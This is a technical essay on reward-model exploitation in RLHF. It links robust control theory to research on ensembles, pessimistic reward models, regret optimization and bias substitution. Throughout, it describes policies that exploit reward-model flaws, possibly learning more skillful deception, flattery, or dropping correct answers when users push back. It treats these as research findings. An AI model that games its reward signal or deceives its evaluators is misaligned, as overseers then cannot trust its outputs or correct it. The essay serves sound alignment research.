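*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post by the research organization FAR.AI, argues that exploitable models will undermine many plans for aligning AI. Most of these plans use a helper model, such as a reward model, to train or supervise a main model. If the helper has flaws, the main model can get a better rating by exploiting them than by doing its task.

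The main counterargument is that, in RLHF, such flaws only make training less efficient. When the policy finds a flaw, people label some of the resulting responses, and the labels correct the reward model. The reward model only has to be right about responses near those the current policy gives, and only until the next batch of labels. On this view, a worse reward model needs more frequent labels, and in the worst case the policy moves from one exploit to another and is useless without being dangerous. RLHF has also worked well commercially, and it seems to need fewer labels as models improve.

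Wolf and colleagues' results partly support this argument, since a few thousand well-placed comparisons prevented the collapse seen in the first round. But the number of labels could become impractical. The developer needs few labels if correcting one flaw also corrects thousands of similar ones, but if people have to see nearly every flaw, the number of labels grows with the number of flaws, which could be exponential in the length of a response. The reward model would then save no work compared with having people judge the policy's responses directly. The problem is likely to be worst when a policy has to learn something its original model couldn't do, because it then needs much more training between labels.

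A policy rewarded for deceptive answers before the reward model is corrected might also learn to deceive more skillfully, and later labels might not fully undo that. Nobody has shown that this happens in ordinary RLHF, and those who think a weak reward model only means collecting more labels expect brief exploits to have little lasting effect. A developer can avoid the question by returning to an earlier checkpoint after each batch of labels and training again with the corrected reward model, so that the final policy was never rewarded for the exploit. Wolf and colleagues' most robust method does this by restarting from the original model in every round, which requires repeating the training.

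More labels can't help if the labelers mistake bad answers for good ones. In the three-answer example, the Bradley–Terry formula would give the odd answer its mistaken score of 2 if people preferred it to an ordinary answer 88 percent of the time. Labeling the optimized policy's answers would then lead to the same score, and more labels would only make the estimate more precise. The efficiency argument therefore assumes that people can recognize a bad answer. That is reasonable for gibberish or missing punctuation, but less so for a long proof or a large program that few people can check.

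The simulations of retraining can't test this assumption. In both Wolf and colleagues' and Asghari and colleagues' experiments, the model that labels the responses also defines the true reward, so its labels are always correct. Bukharin and colleagues' attacks give some evidence about a weaker judge. On the 70B reward model, human judges confirmed 83 percent of the attacks, but Llama 405B confirmed only 24 percent. Part of that gap may be because Llama faced a stricter test, in which it had to give the same verdict with the two responses in either order. Still, a developer who retrained that reward model on Llama's labels would probably have left many of the exploits in place.

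## Optimizing against the worst plausible reward model

New labels correct a reward model's errors only after a policy has started to exploit them. A worst-case design instead considers a set of possible errors and looks for the controller or policy that performs best under the most damaging one. Control engineers developed this approach in the 1980s as H-infinity control.

### Making robustness the objective

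In 1981 George Zames proposed that designers minimize the peak of the sensitivity function, weighted by frequency, instead of an average cost. LQG assumes that designers know the spectrum of the disturbances, and often they don't. Zames also wanted a measure of size that suits feedback loops. If a signal passes through two systems in turn, the H-infinity norm of the pair is at most the product of the two norms, a bound that doesn't hold in general for the H2 norm.

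This property leads to the small-gain theorem, which dates from Zames's work in the 1960s. Suppose the real plant is $1+\delta$ times the model, and let $T=L/(1+L)$. The error $\delta$ adds an extra signal to the loop, and the loop returns it multiplied by $-T$. Each pass around the loop therefore multiplies the signal by at most the size of $\delta$ times the peak of $|T|$. If that product is below 1, the signal dies out and the loop stays stable.

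In Doyle's counterexample with $q=\sigma=1$, $|T|$ peaks at 17.9, at zero frequency. Multiplying this peak by a 5 percent error gives 0.90, so the echoes add up to at most about ten times the original signal. A 6 percent error gives 1.08, and the guarantee no longer holds. The error must stay below $1/17.9$, or 5.6 percent, for the guarantee to hold, which is exactly the upper gain limit of that controller.

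A designer who needs to tolerate a 30 percent error can therefore require the peak of $|T|$ to stay below 3.3 and let a computer search for a controller. Models are usually less accurate at high frequencies, so in practice the designer multiplies $T$ by a weight that matches the expected error at each frequency and requires the weighted peak to stay below 1.

### A game against the disturbance

Early methods for solving such problems were cumbersome and often produced complicated controllers. In 1989 Doyle, Keith Glover, Pramod Khargonekar and Bruce Francis published a solution that, much like LQG, needs only two Riccati equations. The designer chooses a target $\gamma$ for the H-infinity norm. Solving the equations either gives a controller that meets the target or proves that none can. The designer then tries a lower or higher $\gamma$.

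The solution is also the outcome of a game. The controller tries to keep the error and the control effort small, while an opponent chooses the disturbance and pays $\gamma^2$ per unit of its energy. Take the plant $\dot x=x+u+w$, with $x$ measured. The controller minimizes, and the disturbance maximizes,

$$\int_0^\infty \left(x^2+u^2-\gamma^2w^2\right)dt .$$

The best moves are $u=-Px$ and $w=Px/\gamma^2$, where $P$ is the positive solution of

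$$2P+1-\left(1-\frac1{\gamma^2}\right)P^2=0 .$$

The worst disturbance always pushes the state further in the direction it has already gone. As $\gamma$ grows, the penalty on disturbances becomes too large for the opponent to use them, and the solution becomes the ordinary LQR.

| Target $\gamma$ | Controller gain $P$ | Largest amplification of a disturbance | Average cost in white noise | Stable for plant gains above |
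|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (LQR) | 2.41 | 1.85 | 2.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 3.10 | 1.55 | 2.53 | 0.32 |
| 1.5 | 4.04 | 1.37 | 2.85 | 0.25 |
| 1.1 | 12.0 | 1.09 | 6.59 | 0.08 |

Moving away from LQR to lower the worst amplification from 1.85 to 1.55 raises the average cost by only 5 percent. Lowering the amplification to 1.09 nearly triples the cost, and no controller can reach 1.

If the controller has to estimate the state, the designer derives the estimator from the second Riccati equation. Unlike a Kalman filter, this estimator is designed for the opponent's worst disturbance, which depends on the control objective. The designer therefore has to consider the control problem when choosing the estimator. In LQG, the separation principle lets the designer ignore it. Ordinary RLHF also separates estimation from control, since developers fit the reward model before they train the policy, but some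 of the methods below don't.

### Describing the structure of the errors

The small-gain condition can be far too cautious when a plant has several uncertain parts. Suppose two actuators each have an unknown relative error. The errors turn the signals $z_1$ and $z_2$ into $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the rest of the loop returns

$$z_1=0.5\,w_1+10\,w_2,\qquad z_2=0.009\,w_1+0.5\,w_2 .$$

The H-infinity norm of this loop is about 10, so the small-gain theorem guarantees stability only for errors below 10 percent. The limit is this low because an error could leak signal from the first actuator's channel into the second's, and the loop would amplify that leak by a factor of 10. But if each error stays in its own channel, a signal amplified by 10 on the way from the second channel to the first is multiplied by 0.009 on the way back. In that case the loop tolerates errors of up to 125 percent in each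 actuator.

Doyle introduced the structured singular value, $\mu$, in 1982 to make this distinction. It is the reciprocal of the size of the smallest structured error that makes the loop unstable. Michael Safonov independently defined the reciprocal of $\mu$ the same year. Here $\mu$ is 0.8, whereas the unstructured test gives 10. Exact values of $\mu$ are hard to compute for large problems, so engineers usually work with upper and lower bounds.

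A worst-case design can fail by guarding against too many errors or too few. A controller designed to survive impossible errors gives up performance needlessly, while the guarantee doesn't cover any real error the engineer leaves out of the description.

For a reward model, the description of possible errors is an ambiguity set $\mathcal U$ of reward functions. A natural objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{r\in\mathcal U}\;\big[J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

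The reference policy gets zero for every $r$, so the best policy gets at least zero in the worst case. If the true reward is in $\mathcal U$, the trained policy is therefore no worse than the reference policy. The designer fixes the reward-error margin in advance, as in H-infinity control of a feedback loop. Using a KL penalty already amounts to optimizing against the worst reward in one particular set, which the penalty's formula determines. The methods that follow try to build the set from evidence about the reward model.

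### Ensembles

The simplest ambiguity set is a handful of reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. They scored each response by either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a multiple of the variance. The lowest score overrates a response only if all five models do.

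They followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the true reward, but also flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. In best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples, neither conservative score led to any overoptimization. With noisy labels, both reached a true reward about 75 percent higher than the average for single reward models, while the plain average of the five scores still led to overoptimization.

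PPO was harder to protect. Without a KL penalty, the conservative scores reduced the decline but didn't stop it. Adding a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, stopped it with almost no loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered performance a lot.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favorable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. For each task and size, the 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. Yet on summarization and dialogue, when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they gave the highest score to different responses more than half the time.

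Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more, including on high scores for responses that models from other runs scored lower. Ensembles that varied the pretraining seed therefore worked better than ones that varied only the fine-tuning seed, like those of Coste and colleagues. Both kinds beat single reward models, but some flaws were common to every member. As a result, policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

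A rough calculation shows why shared errors matter. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of flawed answer, and each of five reward models overrates 30 percent of them. If the models err independently, all five overrate about 24 kinds. If a shared error makes them all overrate another 1 percent, that adds about 100. The ensemble still catches about 96 percent of the flaws that a single model would miss, but a policy can exploit any one of the rest.

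Taking the lowest score also did worse than the alternatives in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. This method requires the models' scores to have a common zero, which training on comparisons doesn't provide. If one model's scores for a prompt are all high, that model has no effect on the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues corrected for this during training by pulling the two scores in each pair of responses toward a sum of zero, but they still preferred the average, the median, or the average minus the standard deviation.

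Later methods mostly try to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs whose members share a network and differ only in their output layers or in small added sets of weights. This saves computation, but the members also have the same pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues identified as a source of shared errors.

### A region around the reward model's weights

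With an ensemble, the worst-case reward model can differ from one response to the next. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a single worst-case reward function for all responses. Its method, AdvPO, is a form of distributionally robust optimization, which means optimizing against the worst case in an ambiguity set of probability distributions or models.

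A reward model's last layer computes the score as $\phi^Te(x,y)$, where $e$ is a list of features of the prompt and response, and $\phi$ is a list of weights. AdvPO keeps the features fixed and lets the adversary choose any weights close enough to the learned ones. The matrix $M$, which adds up $ee^T$ over the training responses, determines what counts as close. If $g$ is the difference between the policy's average features and those of a set of reference responses, the adversary can lower the policy's advantage by at most

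$$b\,\sqrt{g^TM^{-1}g},$$

where $b$ is the size of the region. Suppose one feature has appeared 10,000 times in training and another only once, each at unit strength and never together. Moving the policy's average by 1 along the rare feature then costs 100 times as much as moving it along the common one.

The calculation also allows uncertainties to cancel. If one response has a rare feature at $+1$ and another has it at $-1$, no change in the feature's weight can lower both scores. A separate penalty on each response would penalize both, whereas AdvPO applies no penalty for that feature if the policy gives the two responses equally often and the reference responses average zero on it. As with $\mu$, describing how the errors depend on one another makes the design less cautious while still covering every error of the kind described.

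Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 and human judges compare the policies' responses. On summarization, AdvPO won 75 percent of comparisons against ordinary PPO and lost 18 percent. Part of that lead came from AdvPO's use of reference responses, which were good summaries. Against a version of PPO that also used them, AdvPO won 55 percent and lost 39 percent. On a noisier dialogue dataset, AdvPO won 35.5 percent of comparisons against that version and lost 25 percent.

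The guarantee depends on the reward model's last-layer features. If none of them indicates whether a quotation is genuine, no choice of weights can penalize a policy for inventing one. The theorem behind the region also assumes an infinitely wide network and leaves a constant error term, which AdvPO omits.

### Choosing the reward model against the policy

Another approach avoids a hard boundary and lets the adversary choose any reward function, at a price for fitting the comparisons badly. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, use the objective

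$$\max_\pi\min_r\;\eta\Big(J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_{\text{base}})-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)+\text{loss}(r),$$

where the loss measures how poorly $r$ predicts the comparisons, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is a baseline policy that the data cover well. A reward function can give the policy's favorite answer a low score only if the data don't contradict it.

Under conditions on the reward functions, the order of the maximum and the minimum doesn't matter. For a given $r$, the best policy is then the KL-penalized optimum $\pi_r$, whose penalized score is $\beta\log Z$. Subtracting the score of a baseline answer $y_0$ leaves

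$$\beta\log Z-r(y_0)=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_0)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0)} .$$

Minimizing this expression makes the baseline answer more likely, exactly as supervised training on that answer would. The game reduces to direct preference optimization (DPO) plus a supervised loss on the baseline answers. DPO trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Liu, Lu and colleagues use the preferred answers in the data as the baseline.

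They give an example with three answers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a single comparison, in which $a$ beats $b$. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy never gives $b$, but it doesn't determine how to divide the probability between $a$ and $c$, so the policy may give $c$, the worst answer, half the time. The supervised loss moves all the probability to $a$.

Their theorem bounds how far the trained policy's true reward can fall short of that of any policy the data cover well. The bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ with $N$ comparisons, even if the data cover bad answers poorly. The theorem requires the true reward to be among the functions the adversary may choose. Its constants are also large. If rewards range from 0 to 3 and the measure of coverage is 1, the bound at 95 percent confidence needs nearly 900,000 comparisons to fall below 1.

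In tests on two 7-billion-parameter models, GPT-4 preferred the new method to DPO in 56 and 54 percent of comparisons. With only 150 prompts per test, neither result is clearly different from 50 percent. The method also scored slightly higher on two chat benchmarks. The supervised loss kept the preferred answers more likely than they were under DPO, but that is only indirect evidence of less overoptimization.

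Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, set up a similar game but keep a separate reward model and drop the KL penalty. They start with an ordinary reward model and use best-of-64 sampling to find responses it scores highly. They then train the reward model to lower those scores relative to the scores of a reference policy's responses, while still fitting the human comparisons, and repeat the process. Best-of-N simplifies the game because it needs no training to adapt to each new version of the reward model.

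They then trained policies on a summarization task with PPO. The table gives how often a language model judge preferred each policy's summary to a human-written one, along with the KL divergence.

| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2 nats) | 7.2% (192.6 nats) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6 nats) | 40.8% (114.0 nats) |

On summarization, the pessimistic reward model prevented the collapse seen with the ordinary one, even when the policy was 114 nats from the reference policy. But its best result was only 0.6 points above that of ordinary PPO with a KL penalty. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, a classifier supplied both the labels and the true reward. The pessimistic method scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary PPO and 95.0 for DPO.

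The guarantee again assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward. It also needs data that cover a good policy, because if no comparison supports an excellent answer, the adversary can mark it down as easily as a bad one.

### Regret instead of value

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that worst-case value is the wrong thing to protect. Their ambiguity set contains distributions of reward functions, since users differ, within a stated Wasserstein distance of the learned reward. This distance measures how much the scores have to change to turn one distribution into the other. A policy's average reward depends only on the mean of the distribution, so for each prompt the set reduces to all rewards $s$ with

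$$\sum_y |s(y)-r(y)|\le\delta .$$

The adversary thus has a total budget $\delta$ to spend on changing the scores. If the goal is to protect value, it spends the whole budget on lowering the policy's most likely response, so the worst-case value is

$$J_r(\pi)-\delta\,\max_y\pi(y).$$

Regret is the gap between the policy and the best policy for the same rewards. To maximize it, the adversary can instead spend the whole budget on raising one response that scores well but that the policy seldom gives. The worst-case regret is

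$$\delta+\max_y\big(r(y)-\delta\,\pi(y)\big)-J_r(\pi).$$

Suppose three responses score 1, 0.6 and 0, and the budget is 1. The formulas give these policies:

| Policy | Probabilities | Average score | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the top score | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Best worst-case value | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Best worst-case regret | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

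The value-protecting policy splits its probability evenly between the top two responses, whether the second scores 0.6 or 0.9. The regret-protecting policy gives the second response 30 percent of the probability when it scores 0.6 and 45 percent when it scores 0.9.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the true reward ranks the responses in the same order as the scores, the regret-protecting policy is at least as good as the value-protecting one. But in that case no protection is needed, because always choosing the top score is better than either. In the example, if the scores are exactly right, always choosing the top score earns 1, protecting regret earns 0.88 and protecting value earns 0.80. If the first response is really worth 0, they earn 0, 0.18 and 0.30, so protecting value does best.

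The problem can't be solved exactly for a language model, which has too many possible responses, so Wang and colleagues modify GRPO. This relative of PPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and rewards each one by how far it scores above the group's average. Wang and colleagues add a bonus for high-scoring, low-probability responses, which keeps the policy from concentrating on one response. In their main version, the bonus is spread over the group and the budget grows with the policy's KL divergence from its starting point.

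The policy had 0.5 billion parameters and trained against a reward model that agreed with a separate gold model on 85.7 percent of comparisons. No method used a KL penalty. The table shows each method's largest gain in true reward over the initial policy at any point in training, averaged over five seeds.

| Method | Peak true reward | KL divergence at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, main version | 1.43 | 32 |
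| GRPO | 1.27 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| Worst-case regret, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 29 |
| Ensemble, average minus variance | 1.00 | 36 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 | 33 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 33 |

Protecting value did much worse than using no protection, which supports the complaint that it is too cautious. The evidence for protecting regret is mixed. The simpler version did slightly worse than PPO and GRPO, so the gain depends on how the method spreads the bonus and sets the budget. Wang and colleagues also used the gold model to estimate the starting budget and tune the other settings, which a developer without access to the true reward couldn't do.

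The ensembles in this comparison used smaller networks than the main reward model, so their low scores don't refute Coste and colleagues' results. When Wang and colleagues used a larger reward model that agreed with the gold model on 95.2 percent of comparisons, the methods performed similarly. Even the main version raised the peak but didn't remove the later decline.

### Which errors the set contains

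These guarantees all require the ambiguity set to contain the true reward, but that doesn't ensure a good policy. In the earlier three-answer example, one answer in a million is odd, with a true reward of −1 and a score of 2. We treat each kind of answer as a single response and make each ambiguity set just large enough to include the true reward.

| What the designer limits | Limit | What the design protects | True reward of the resulting policy |
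|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the errors | 3 | Regret | −0.33 |
| Sum of the errors | 3 | Gain over the reference policy | 0.10 |
| Root-mean-square error on the reference policy's answers | 0.003 | Gain over the reference policy | 0.998 |
| Average size of error on the reference policy's answers | 0.000003 | Value | 0.99998 |

The regret-protecting policy gives the odd answer two-thirds of the time. Its regret stays within the guaranteed bound, but the policy is far worse than the reference policy, so a guarantee about regret doesn't provide a reward-error margin. The policy in the second row has a margin only because it stays at the reference policy. It stays there because shifting probability from ordinary to good answers gains 1 point of score per unit but could lose 3 in the worst case.

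The last two sets lead to nearly perfect policies because they include the fact that large errors occur only on answers the reference policy rarely gives. The third row is Laidlaw and colleagues' $\chi^2$ penalty, and the fourth is a quantilizer that samples from the top tenth. A worst-case design for reward models therefore needs to specify where the errors are as well as how large they can be, much as $\mu$ does for a plant.

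Alex Appel's work on infrafunctions (2023) covers the general case of such problems. An ordinary utility function gives each outcome a value, and a policy's value is the average over its outcomes. An infrafunction instead values a policy at its lowest average under any utility function in a set. An agent that maximizes an ordinary utility function never needs to randomize, but the best policy for an infrafunction may have to, as in the example with scores of 1, 0.6 and 0. The theory explains why an agent might hedge without regarding its randomness as a mistake, but it doesn't specify which utility functions a developer should include.

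Control engineers can often answer the corresponding question by measurement. They can draw a boundary around measurements like those Seiler and colleagues plot for hard disk drives. The next drive manufactured will probably fall inside it, because the controller doesn't affect how the factory builds drives.

A developer can measure a reward model's errors in the same way on the reference policy's responses, but optimization then shifts the policy toward different ones. In the three-answer example, the limit of 0.003 is easy to calculate only because the odd answer is already known.

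The available substitutes measure something narrower. An ensemble's disagreement reflects the random choices made in training, and AdvPO's region reflects how much data the reward model has for each of its features. Eisenstein and colleagues note that calculated uncertainty sets account for the finite number of comparisons but not for what the model learned in pretraining. None of these methods covers a mistake the labelers make consistently, because every plausible reward model will share it.

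## Fixes that move the error elsewhere

Worst-case design requires developers to describe the possible errors in advance. More often, they find and correct flaws one at a time, for example by deducting points for length when a reward model favors long answers. The policy may then exploit a different flaw. Feedback control has a similar, unavoidable tradeoff, described by Bode's integral, in which reducing sensitivity to disturbances at some frequencies increases it at others.

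### Bode's sensitivity integral

For a stable loop transfer function $L$, the logarithm of the sensitivity function $S$ integrates to zero over all frequencies. Unstable poles $p_k$ in $L$ raise the total:

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega=\pi\sum_k \mathrm{Re}(p_k),$$

This holds for any linear, single-input, single-output loop that is closed-loop stable, provided that $L$ has at least two more poles than zeros. If $L$ has unstable poles, the total increase in log-sensitivity at some frequencies must exceed the total decrease at others.

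Suppose feedback has to cut disturbances to 10 percent of their size at all frequencies up to 3 radians per second. That band contributes $3\ln 0.1=-6.9$ to the integral. Suppose also that the loop has almost no effect above 40 radians per second, where $S$ is close to 1. The range in between, 37 radians per second wide, must contribute $+6.9$. If the designer spreads the increase evenly, $S$ is $e^{6.9/37}=1.21$ throughout that range. An unstable pole at 6 radians per second adds $6\pi=18.8$ to the total and raises $S$ across the same range to 2.01. The table repeats the calculation for other targets and for a loop that works only up to 10 radians per second.

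| Disturbances below 3 rad/s shrink to | Stable, up to 40 rad/s | Unstable pole at 6, up to 40 rad/s | Stable, up to 10 rad/s | Unstable pole at 6, up to 10 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.06 | 1.76 | 1.35 | 20 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 2.01 | 2.68 | 40 |
| 1% | 1.45 | 2.42 | 7.20 | 106 |

The integral fixes the total but not the peak. Doyle's plant has two unstable poles at 1, so the total is $2\pi$ for his LQG controller at $q=\sigma=1$ and for any other stable controller whose loop falls off fast enough. His controller is fragile because it amplifies slow disturbances by a factor of 19, which the integral doesn't require.

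### An airplane that was almost too unstable

In *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture first given in 1989, Stein (2003) compares a control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but not get rid of it. Hardware behaves predictably only up to some frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth, and all the dirt has to fit below that frequency.

Balancing a broomstick on one hand is a familiar example. A stick of length $\ell$ with its weight at the top has an unstable pole at $\sqrt{g/\ell}$, where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity, and a person's available bandwidth is roughly 10 to 15 radians per second. If the bandwidth is 12 and the sensitivity is the same at every frequency up to that limit, the sensitivity is 2.3 for a stick one meter long, 4.5 for 30 centimeters and 8.3 for 15 centimeters. A shorter stick therefore leaves less room for mistakes, whatever strategy the person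 uses.

The X-29, an experimental airplane with forward-swept wings, had an unstable pole of up to 6 radians per second. Its bending fuselage and the sampling rate of its computers limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second. Stein calculated from these numbers that the peak sensitivity could not be below about 1.75, which allowed a phase margin of about 35 degrees, short of the military standard of 45. Several design teams had used automated design methods that hid this limit, and they accepted that it was real late in the project, after heated arguments. The airplane flew under a special exemption, and its response in flight tests closely matched Stein's calculation.

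Engineers can reduce the unavoidable sensitivity by building a less unstable airplane or using faster hardware, but not by designing a cleverer controller. After a prototype of the Saab JAS 39 fighter crashed in 1989, media reports blamed control laws that became unstable when the control surfaces couldn't move fast enough. Stein notes that engineers can allow for slow surfaces by designing for a lower bandwidth, but that this makes the sensitivity worse because of Bode's integral.

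### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing a single bias from a reward model can push the policy toward other biases, because biases such as a preference for length, confidence or flattery are correlated.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. They subtracted $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens from each score, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran four random seeds at each penalty level, each for 600 training steps with a KL weight of 0.02.

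| | Before training | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on the trivia | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

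The length penalty shortened responses as intended and did not change multiple-choice accuracy, but at $\lambda=8$ the model was much less accurate on open-ended questions and slightly more confident. Training without a penalty caused neither the loss of accuracy nor the rise in confidence, so the penalty was responsible. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to reward models tending to favor confident answers and to the length penalty discouraging hedging, which takes extra words.

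The experiment supports the first half of this explanation better than the second. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, but 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Results also varied widely between runs, with a 95 percent interval of 29 to 52 percent for trivia accuracy at $\lambda=8$. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward model's tendency to score confident answers higher caused the change, or whether the penalized models declined to answer more often. They used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

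Penalizing length didn't measurably increase flattery in the training experiment, even though flattering responses tended to be shorter in a separate dataset. In that dataset, eight models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the responses that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the training experiment, the model abandoned 58, 65 and 60 percent of its correct answers when a user questioned them at the three penalty levels, with no significant change. This is a different kind of flattery, and the test wasn't very sensitive because the untrained model already gave in 65 percent of the time.

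### Possible outcomes of a fix

Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the true reward doesn't depend on it once the other features are held fixed. They compare the KL-penalized optimal policies before and after a fix and classify the result by how the true reward and the untargeted spurious features changed.

| | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
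|---|---|---|
| True reward rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| True reward stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral bias substitution |
| True reward falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

A further category, audit-distribution sensitivity, covers methods whose results depend on the data the developer used to estimate the bias. For example, a length correction fitted to human judgments might succeed where one fitted to a language model's judgments fails.

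Lamparth and colleagues classify the run at $\lambda=8$ as harmful substitution, using trivia accuracy as the true reward. If they had used multiple-choice accuracy instead, the same run would count as neutral. The classification also doesn't require the second feature to have caused the drop in accuracy. A model that became slightly more confident and, for unrelated reasons, less accurate would get the same classification.

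### Why scores on fixed data can't separate the outcomes

Developers usually check a repaired reward model on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues call this set the audit distribution and prove that no score computed from it can always distinguish successful mitigation, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection, even if the score uses the true reward of every response in the set.

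The proof describes each response by three numbers, which can stand for its length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, and the reward model adds all three. The fix removes length, leaving confidence plus quality. In the audit data the three numbers are independent and normally distributed. The reference policy's responses are also normal, but with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ in which length may be correlated with the other two. If a reward has weights $c$ on the three numbers, the KL-penalized optimum shifts their averages by $\Sigma c/\beta$. Removing length from the reward therefore changes average confidence by $-\Sigma_{12}/\beta$ and average quality by $-\Sigma_{13}/\beta$, where $\Sigma_{12}$ is the correlation of length with confidence and $\Sigma_{13}$ its correlation with quality. At $\beta=1$, four reference policies give four outcomes:

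| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit data and both versions of the reward model are the same in every row, so every audit score is too.

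The third row is an odd example of substitution because confidence falls. The policy exploited both biases before the fix and exploits both less afterward, but a change in either direction counts as substitution under the definition. The theorem still holds if the correlation between length and confidence is −0.5 instead of 0.5 in the middle two rows, because confidence then rises by 0.5 and nothing else in the table changes. A negative correlation is also more realistic, because hedging makes an answer longer and less confident.

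The theorem assumes that the audit data don't come from the reference policy. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that if they do, a developer who knows $\beta$ can reweight the data by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what the optimized policy will do. This works badly when the optimized policy favors responses the reference policy rarely gives, as in the example with one odd answer in a million.

The theorem also shows only that this can happen, not how often it does. Audit scores are still informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which ten reward models' accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of the responses they selected by best-of-N, and 0.61 with the quality of policies trained by PPO. However, accuracy doesn't detect changes in scale. Halving all of a reward model's scores leaves its rankings unchanged but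 affects the policy in the same way as doubling $\beta$, so a fix that shrinks the scores can appear to remove a bias when it has only weakened the optimization.

A second theorem gives a sufficient test. The developer optimizes one policy against the original reward model and another against the repaired version, then measures the true reward and every spurious feature that the repair did not target in both policies' responses. This always identifies the outcome, but only because those measurements define the outcomes. It also requires the true reward and a complete list of spurious features, and a developer with both would have little need for a reward model. Lamparth and colleagues accept that, in practice, a test can rule out substitution only among the features it measures. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and flattery, with two or more reference policies.

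### How published fixes have done

Lamparth and colleagues retested two published methods for removing length bias, using five reward models to pick the best of 64 responses. One method fits a curve of score against length across all prompts and subtracts it from the scores. On the open-ended prompts of the AlpacaEval benchmark, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But picking the best response only involves comparing responses to the same prompt, and among those the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. With one reward model, accuracy on grade-school math fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent.

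The other method, which some of the same researchers developed, removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activations. It brought the correlation within AlpacaEval prompts closer to zero for all five reward models and improved the selected responses for four of them. So fixing a single bias can help, although the retest didn't measure whether other biases had grown.

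They also surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to certify successful mitigation. In five, including the two methods they retested themselves, true reward fell in at least one setting. Another twelve measured an improvement in the optimized policy's responses but didn't measure the other spurious features that the test requires. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the fix's effect on the policy's true reward. These figures are little help in estimating how common substitution is, because the five include the activation method, which improved results for four out of five reward models, and many of the other 25 may have worked as intended.

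### Effort and unmeasured qualities

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that no fix can end the problem. They adapt an economic model of employees who neglect the parts of a job that their employer can't measure. They start from five axioms:

- The quality of an output has several dimensions.
- An evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
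- The agent responds to the evaluation.
- The agent's resources are finite.
- Combining tools creates new dimensions of quality.

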